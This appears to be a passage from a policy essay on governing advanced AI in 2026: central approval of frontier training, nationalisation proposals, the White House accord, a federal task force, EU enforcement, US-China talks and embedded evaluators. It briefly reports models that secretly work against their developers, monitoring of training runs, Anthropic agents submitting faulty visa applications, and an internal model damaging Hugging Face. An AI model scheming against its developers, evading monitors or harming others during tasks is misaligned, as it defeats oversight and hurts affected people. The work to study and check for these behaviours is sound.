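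A mixed design gives one authority the final say over a few dangerous activities and leaves the rest to others. For example, a central body might have to approve any attempt to train a significantly more capable model, while companies, cities and hospitals decide for themselves how to use existing models. Hayek's objection to planning would therefore apply only weakly to this design.

Forethought suggests two versions. In the first, several companies compete but need approval from a central body before training something much more powerful. In the second, a central project does only the initial training and the safety tests, and must share models almost as good as its best with private firms, which adapt and sell them. The second version ends the race to train the largest model but puts more power in one place. Forethought also proposes making a leading company sell the weights of its older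 models, trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best, so that nobody gets too far ahead.

In the five-actor calculation, a mixed design is meant to stop the racing while still letting developers contain each other's errors. If approval rules cut each developer's chance of error from 2 per cent back to 1, and the others still contain nine errors in ten, the total chance of an uncontained error falls from 1 per cent to about half a per cent. But if the central body's approval test misses a danger, all the developers share that flaw too, so they would need freedom to run their own tests.

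Countries already govern some dangerous products this way. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer but leaves each government to decide how. Production of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, was supposed to end worldwide by 2010. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions had been rising since about 2012, and a year later others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The violation took years to find even though CFC-11 mixes into the air, where any country can measure it. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace, though it needs chips and a lot of electricity.

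A central limit can fail if nobody is able to enforce it, as nuclear inspection shows. States run their own reactors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty that required it to accept full inspections, and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency could report North Korea to the UN Security Council but had no power to stop it.

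Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 proposes a national law under which competing companies would keep building AI and officials would control when it became more powerful. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the law would let the government block models that independent tests found unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Critics in the same article say the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

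The scope of an authority limited to a few activities may also grow. If developers learn to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the chips, the authority has to lower its threshold, and many more laboratories need its approval. After several such steps, it would be supervising ordinary businesses. Someone other than the authority therefore has to decide when to expand the list of dangerous activities.

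### Proposals for national control

The best-known official proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission wanted Congress to give AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts and to give their supplies top priority in defence purchasing. It did not ask the government to take over the laboratories, and several companies could have shared the money, so the plan need not have produced a single actor.

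The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission's report contained no evidence that China was racing to build AGI. If China was not racing, an American crash programme intended to win the race could start one. Two weeks later, Forethought similarly warned that a merger in the West might prompt one in China.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 made state control a more immediate question. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry. They then labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

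Both sides of the nationalisation debate can cite this dispute. Supporters can say that no private company should decide how an elected government defends the country. Opponents can reply that a state laboratory would have had no owner able to refuse and no standing to sue the government. The opponents' argument is stronger if the priority is correcting a mistaken goal. It shows only that somebody could refuse, not that the company's judgement was better.

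Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders made a different case in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026). They argue that the two companies may never make lasting profits, because a new model loses its value within months and competitors give similar ones away. If investors abandon them, Schneier and Sanders say, the government should turn the companies' research into national laboratories overseen by Congress. Local or regional utilities would run the data centres, as they run water and power. The companies would no longer repeat one another's training runs to impress investors, and the public could demand openness about how the models work.

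Some readers of Schneier's blog called the plan a bailout and said other firms would buy whatever was worth keeping. Others did not trust the present administration, or any administration, to run AI for the public good. Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress to prevent misuse of the laboratories, but do not explain what would happen if Congress and the president both wanted to misuse them.

Their condition had also not been met by the end of the year, because Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. And nationalising two companies would leave Google, Meta and xAI in business. As with the commission's plan, the state would have a bigger role in a field with several competitors.

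### Who holds authority at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, no company has a clear technical lead or the final say over advanced AI. In mid-November, Mowshowitz's *AI #195* described new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of ability and trailed it by three points on another. Each company decides for itself what to train and when to stop. Anthropic, for example, said in November that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

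The American government has mostly asked AI companies for promises. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to monitor its models in training and in use, and to have an internal team and then outside auditors check that the monitoring works. Independent board members review the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal means of enforcement and does not seem to cover the rest of the industry.

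On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the group told laboratories in mid-October to report incidents. Under its charter, it is to consider whether the law should require such reports, and it has 120 days to advise the president (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Representative Lori Trahan complained that Congress has not authorised the group.

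Clayton speaks as though he had more power than that. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) quotes his view that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". His example was a set of tests between May and August in which Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton said the government had told Anthropic at once to help the organisations affected and prevent a repeat. Because he also runs the intelligence agencies, he can expect a company to listen, but it would be responding to pressure, since he has no licence to revoke. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman is one of Clayton's deputies on the task force, has legal powers and is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices.

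The European Union has the strongest rules written specifically for these companies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order its withdrawal from the European market and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. American companies are subject to these powers because they want European customers. The Commission has much less power over a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

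The United States and China have begun to talk, but neither has given up any authority. They agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they planned to meet by November. The two governments' statements differ mainly in whether they call the subject "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said before the November meeting that the two sides would also compare ways of testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

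After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed to keep people involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that Trump spoke of joint safety mechanisms, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that his government tightened its controls the same week to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. An incident channel could help one government learn sooner of a danger in the other's laboratories, but it would not let either order a laboratory in the other country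 to stop.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, are the newest check. In September Amodei promised to give them access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will look for models that secretly work against their developers and test whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

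OpenAI's programme is narrower than the pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the access "much more restrictive" than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but agrees that OpenAI has not kept its word. In this fair test of the race to be safer, a rival's example got OpenAI to make the same promise within a day and to deliver part of it two months later. The evaluators inspect and report, but OpenAI still decides what to do about anything they find.

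American law could change this in 2027. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Wiblin's count. He thinks whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports could attract large majorities from both parties. Those measures would help outsiders detect failures sooner. A law that let officials block a model, as Amodei proposes, would be harder to pass, because Trump opposes binding rules and could veto it. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.
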